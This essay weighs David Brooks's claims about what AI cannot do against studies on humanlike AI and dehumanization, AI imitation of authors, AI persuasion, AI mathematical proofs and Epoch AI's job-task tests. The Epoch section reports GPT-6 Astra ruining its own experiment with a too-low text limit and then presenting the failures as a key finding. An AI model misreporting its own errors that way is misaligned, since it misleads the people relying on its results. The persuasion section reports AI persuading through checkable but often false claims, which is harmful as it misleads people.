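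Two later experiments involved real money. In one, 280 people read an article that described AI either as emotionally gifted or as unable to really feel. They then rated an average person on a scale from 0 for an object to 100 for a fully mature human being. Those who had read about emotionally gifted AI gave an average rating of 78, compared with 83 for the others (d = 0.27). Everyone then read about harsh working conditions at Amazon and chose the gift card they wanted if they won a draw. Of those who had read about emotionally gifted AI, 65 percent chose Amazon over Costco, compared with 52 percent of the others. In the other experiment, 331 people read about a customer service assistant and could give a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for human staff. When the assistant seemed emotionally perceptive, 37 percent donated the bonus, compared with about 50 percent when it did not.

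These are respectable experiments, with plans registered in advance and similar results for robots, therapy programs and virtual assistants. But the effects on how people rated other people were small, and several key results in the two money experiments only just pass the usual test for ruling out chance. In the five main experiments, participants watched a clip or read a description and answered questions soon afterward, without talking to a chatbot. Kim and McGill say only that brief exposure changed attitudes "at least transiently". Brooks's claim is about a society in which people talk to AI for years. Over that time the effect might build up, or it might wear off as talking machines become ordinary.

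The experiments also don't support the general claim that thinking highly of bots makes people think less of each other. In a study of 651 people, those who read about an AI therapist that responds to subtle emotions rated other people as slightly less human than a control group did (d = 0.21), but those who read about a brilliant AI that diagnoses illness did not. When Kim and McGill told people that the dancing robot could also see X-rays and infrared, the effect reversed, and people rated humans as more human (d = 0.37). Apparently the robot now seemed so unlike a person that people seemed more human by contrast. So admiring a machine's intelligence may do no harm, and an obviously superhuman machine could even raise our opinion of one another. A companion chatbot that seems to care about its user is more worrying.

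Evidence from people's real lives is harder to interpret. *Blurring the Boundary between Consumers and Consumption Objects* reports four studies in which people who used humanlike devices also tended to dehumanize others more. But people who already think poorly of others may be more drawn to such devices. To test Brooks's claim properly, researchers would have to assign people to use a companion chatbot or not, follow them for months, and see how they treat their families and coworkers.

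LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025) recommends that companies emphasize how AI differs from humans and remind customers when they are dealing with a real person. Brooks has emphasized those differences since 2023. In the gift card experiment, the second group read an article, much like one of his columns, explaining that AI can't feel emotions as people do. The experiment had no neutral group, so we can't tell whether the enthusiastic article lowered people's opinion of human beings or the skeptical one raised it.

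## Have his claims about what AI cannot do held up?

In *Critique of ‘Many People Fear A.I. They Shouldn’t’ by David Brooks*, Axel Ahlqvist objects that Brooks says AI will never replace the human mind but names no testable ability that AI will always lack. Most of the qualities Brooks says AI lacks, such as consciousness, concern what it is like to be someone. Ahlqvist points out that an AI with every human ability but no consciousness could still do people's jobs, because employers pay for output, not conscious experience.

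Ahlqvist also objects to the word "never", arguing that because evolution produced human intelligence, AI could stay behind forever only if evolution had produced some ability that science can't reproduce. Ahlqvist suggests that with enough computing power, engineers might simulate a brain or even evolution. This is a good argument against "never", but it has little bearing on chatbots, which were not built by simulating a brain. Brooks could drop the word and still be right about the AI people use now.

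The best defense of Brooks is that some of his claims are about experience, not performance. His claim that AI has no emotions could be true even if AI writes good condolence letters. A widow who receives a beautifully worded letter may still care whether anyone was sorry. Ahlqvist's remark about pay is true of jobs but not of how people choose their friends.

But if the things AI lacks make no difference to what it produces, as this reply implies, Brooks can't use them to tell students which skills will keep them employable. He also can't expect AI's failures to reveal who we are, because there may be none.

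But Brooks has made other claims that people can test, most of them in his 2023 list of six skills.

### A personal voice

Brooks put a distinct personal voice first on that list because AI prose was so impersonal. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tests this fairly directly. Writers with master's degrees in creative writing competed against ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson. 28 expert readers (the writers themselves, who never judged their own work) and 516 college-educated general readers compared the excerpts in pairs without knowing who had written which.

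When the chatbots were given only instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human excerpts for both style and quality (odds ratios of 0.16 and 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference). Their complaint about AI prose was much the same as Brooks's. General readers apparently didn't mind it. They had no clear preference on style and leaned toward AI on quality.

The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately for each of 30 authors by continuing its training on that author's complete works. The study's statistical model now gave experts a 74 percent chance of choosing the AI excerpt for style and a 58 percent chance for quality. For general readers, the figures were 80 and 70 percent. A leading AI detector caught only 3 percent of these excerpts, compared with 97 percent of the earlier ones. The fine-tuned excerpts no longer had the quirks, such as a high density of clichés,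 that had put the experts off.

This counts against the claim that AI prose has to be bland. Brooks had said the prose was flat because there was no person with a life behind it, but extra training removed the flatness at a median cost of $81 per author, and there was still no such person. The models were also old by the standards of late 2026 (ChatGPT was running GPT-4o). Cowen's 2022 guess that bots might soon copy the best-known writers effectively has held up better.

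The contest doesn't show that AI can develop a voice of its own, which is what Brooks wants students to do. The model imitated writers who had spent decades developing theirs. The human writers were also imitating, so they weren't doing what they do best, and the 450-word pieces were much shorter than a novel. Still, a distinctive voice protects a writer less if anyone can copy it for $81. Brooks declined to find out how well AI could write one of his columns, but he has written about 2,000 that a model could be trained on.

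*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes a version of the contest with the same numbers of expert writers and authors to imitate, so it is probably not independent confirmation. Experts preferred the human writing 82.7 percent of the time before fine-tuning and the AI writing 62 percent of the time after it. Brooks hoped that AI would send people back to their own talents, but when these expert writers learned in interviews afterward that they had preferred AI writing, they became less confident in their own taste.

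### Connecting with an audience

Presentation skills came second on Brooks's list. He meant speeches and gatherings, but the best recent experiments are on written conversation, so they are only partly relevant. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), 6,923 people chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

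The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions 8.3 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did, and AI moved opinions another 4.6 points. None of the 275 people who competed against AI in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as AI's average.

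In the fourth experiment, 18 professional canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and Claude raised an extra 21.3 pence.

AI seems to have won mainly by delivering more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human length and speed, it tied with debaters who had since received eight hours of coaching. Persuasion tracked the number of checkable claims in the conversation more closely than the number of accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

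The result is less damaging to Brooks's advice about public speaking than it first appears, because neither a person nor a machine can deliver 300 words in a second while talking at a pace people can follow. But a tie with coached champions is hardly a sign that machines "will not replicate" these skills. Brooks might also have expected the human persuaders to do better when they relied on stories, the other person's values or careful listening. They reported doing so in 71 percent of their conversations, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones built on facts.

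Most of the persuasion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had done anything like what Brooks's best teachers did for him, which nobody would expect from a 14-minute chat with a stranger.

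### Empathy

Brooks wrote in 2023 that machine thinking is poor at understanding the individual in front of it. In the charity experiment, people rated AI as more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to. These ratings are much better evidence about whether AI can make people feel understood than about whether it understands them, since a long and attentive reply can make a good impression without being perceptive. When the researchers shortened and slowed AI's replies in an earlier experiment, people's ratings of how well their partner understood them fell by 6.8 points out of 100.

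The setting was also poorly suited to empathy, because the canvassers wanted a donation and the people they wrote to were not in distress. A better test of Brooks's claim would have an AI and a human each talk to the same person, predict what she thinks and feels about something that matters to her, and then check their predictions with her.

People in these experiments didn't know whether they were talking to a machine, and knowing might change how they felt about it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, but the same may not be true of sympathy. An argument about rail fares is equally good whoever makes it, but a kind message from a friend is partly evidence that the friend cares. If the recipient learns that a chatbot wrote it, that evidence is gone. So AI could win every blind test of empathy and still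 not give people everything they want from empathy.

### Original thought

Two of the skills Brooks considers distinctively human, childlike creativity and an unusual worldview, depend on having ideas that a machine wouldn't. In 2024 he described AI as combining ideas that people had already produced. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture.

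The mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed this conjecture in 1991. Waves can focus very sharply, but the conjecture says they can't stay that way for long, so at a typical moment the focusing is much milder than in the worst case. Three mathematicians proved it in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI's proof covers every dimension and settles two other famous problems that follow from the conjecture. The company had the proof on October 18 and a version verified by the proof-checking program Lean a day later. 杨 (2026) reported in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that the key to the proof was a newly constructed auxiliary equation.

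If the three mathematicians' proof counts as original, then the model's does too. Brooks could say that the model was still recombining existing mathematics, but in that sense the mathematicians were as well.

It was not a lucky exception. Earlier that month OpenAI had released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying many cases. Most were general arguments. The model produced nothing publishable on roughly nine in ten of the problems it was given, but human experts had not solved those either.

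This evidence is more relevant to whether AI can have a new idea than to the kind of creativity Brooks took from Gopnik. Her four-year-old chose to wonder about the clock tower, whereas OpenAI's model worked on questions that mathematicians had already decided were worth asking. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

The evidence on playfulness is more anecdotal. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to make the most impressive thing he could share with his readers, and in a single attempt it produced a video with a twist ending. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) finds creativity, judgment and cleverness in the video and rates it at about the level of a human expert. That is one enthusiast's opinion, but GPT-3, the model Gopnik wrote about, could not have made anything like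 it.

### Judgment

The strongest support for Brooks's claims comes from tests of judgment, a large part of what he means by situational awareness. The research group Epoch AI has been testing whether models can do its staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch scored the results against the standards it applies to employees, and a score of 100 percent would mean it could safely hand the task to a model.

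*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. The models were better at clearly defined work such as coding than at open-ended work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their text limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher who saw a fifth of her runs come back empty would probably suspect her own settings first. That instinct is very close to the practical feel for a situation that Brooks had in mind.

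Newer models still have this problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November none of six models met Epoch's employee standard on any task. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The reused ideas lend some support to Brooks's advice to be unpredictable. They also suggest that AI is more original when it has a definite target, such as a conjecture to prove, than when it has to decide what is worth investigating.

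But these scores don't support the idea of a permanent limit. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. Fable 5.2's score was 17 points higher than its predecessor's in October, although the two rounds may not be strictly comparable. Hong and colleagues also say that when an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job in February, AI failed every task. By October, they had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Brooks told Cowen that AI doesn't have judgment, but Epoch's results suggest that its judgment is poor but improving.

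Epoch's tasks also cover only part of situational awareness. They are all desk work, and Brooks thinks people hold this kind of knowledge partly in the body. The scores don't show how an AI would handle a tense meeting or a sick child.

### What output can't settle

It would be strange for a person to prove a conjecture that had stood since 1991 and then overlook a setting that had ruined her own experiment. Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, discusses this unevenness in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. A person who is good at one thing is usually good at similar things, but this is often not true of AI. Mitchell's example is a word problem about counting kiwis. Several models did much worse on it when researchers added the irrelevant fact that five of the kiwis were small. Newer models may no longer have this weakness. By November 2026 Mollick thought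 the unevenness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which made it harder to describe.

Mitchell argues that seeming to understand language isn't the same as understanding it as people do. A system can also be right for the wrong reasons. One neural network identified malignant skin lesions very accurately, but partly by detecting rulers, which doctors tend to place beside the lesions that worry them. And people who design tests for humans assume that whoever takes them hasn't memorized large parts of the internet.

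A high score doesn't prove understanding, but researchers can still investigate it by changing the wording, removing misleading cues such as the ruler, or setting an unsolved problem. A new proof is strong evidence of some kind of mathematical understanding, because there was no answer to memorize. Mitchell concludes from the models' odd failures that whatever picture of the world they have is "not like ours". Brooks makes the much stronger claim that they have no understanding at all, which odd failures alone are not enough to support.

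Claims about consciousness and emotion are harder to judge, because better tests of performance may not help. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of people's writing about their feelings, so a model could describe grief convincingly whether or not it felt any. Failing a test wouldn't show that a model feels nothing either, since a newborn baby can feel pain and would score zero on every one of Epoch's tasks. Mitchell notes that a language model has no body and no desires of its own. This may be a reason to doubt that it feels anything, but it is based on how the model is made rather than on what it can do.

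Brooks does have one view that connects feeling to performance, the one he shares with Hume about reason and the passions. If he means that nobody can think well without emotion, then the local smoothing proof implies that either the model has something that functions as emotion does, or emotion is less necessary to good thinking than he supposed.
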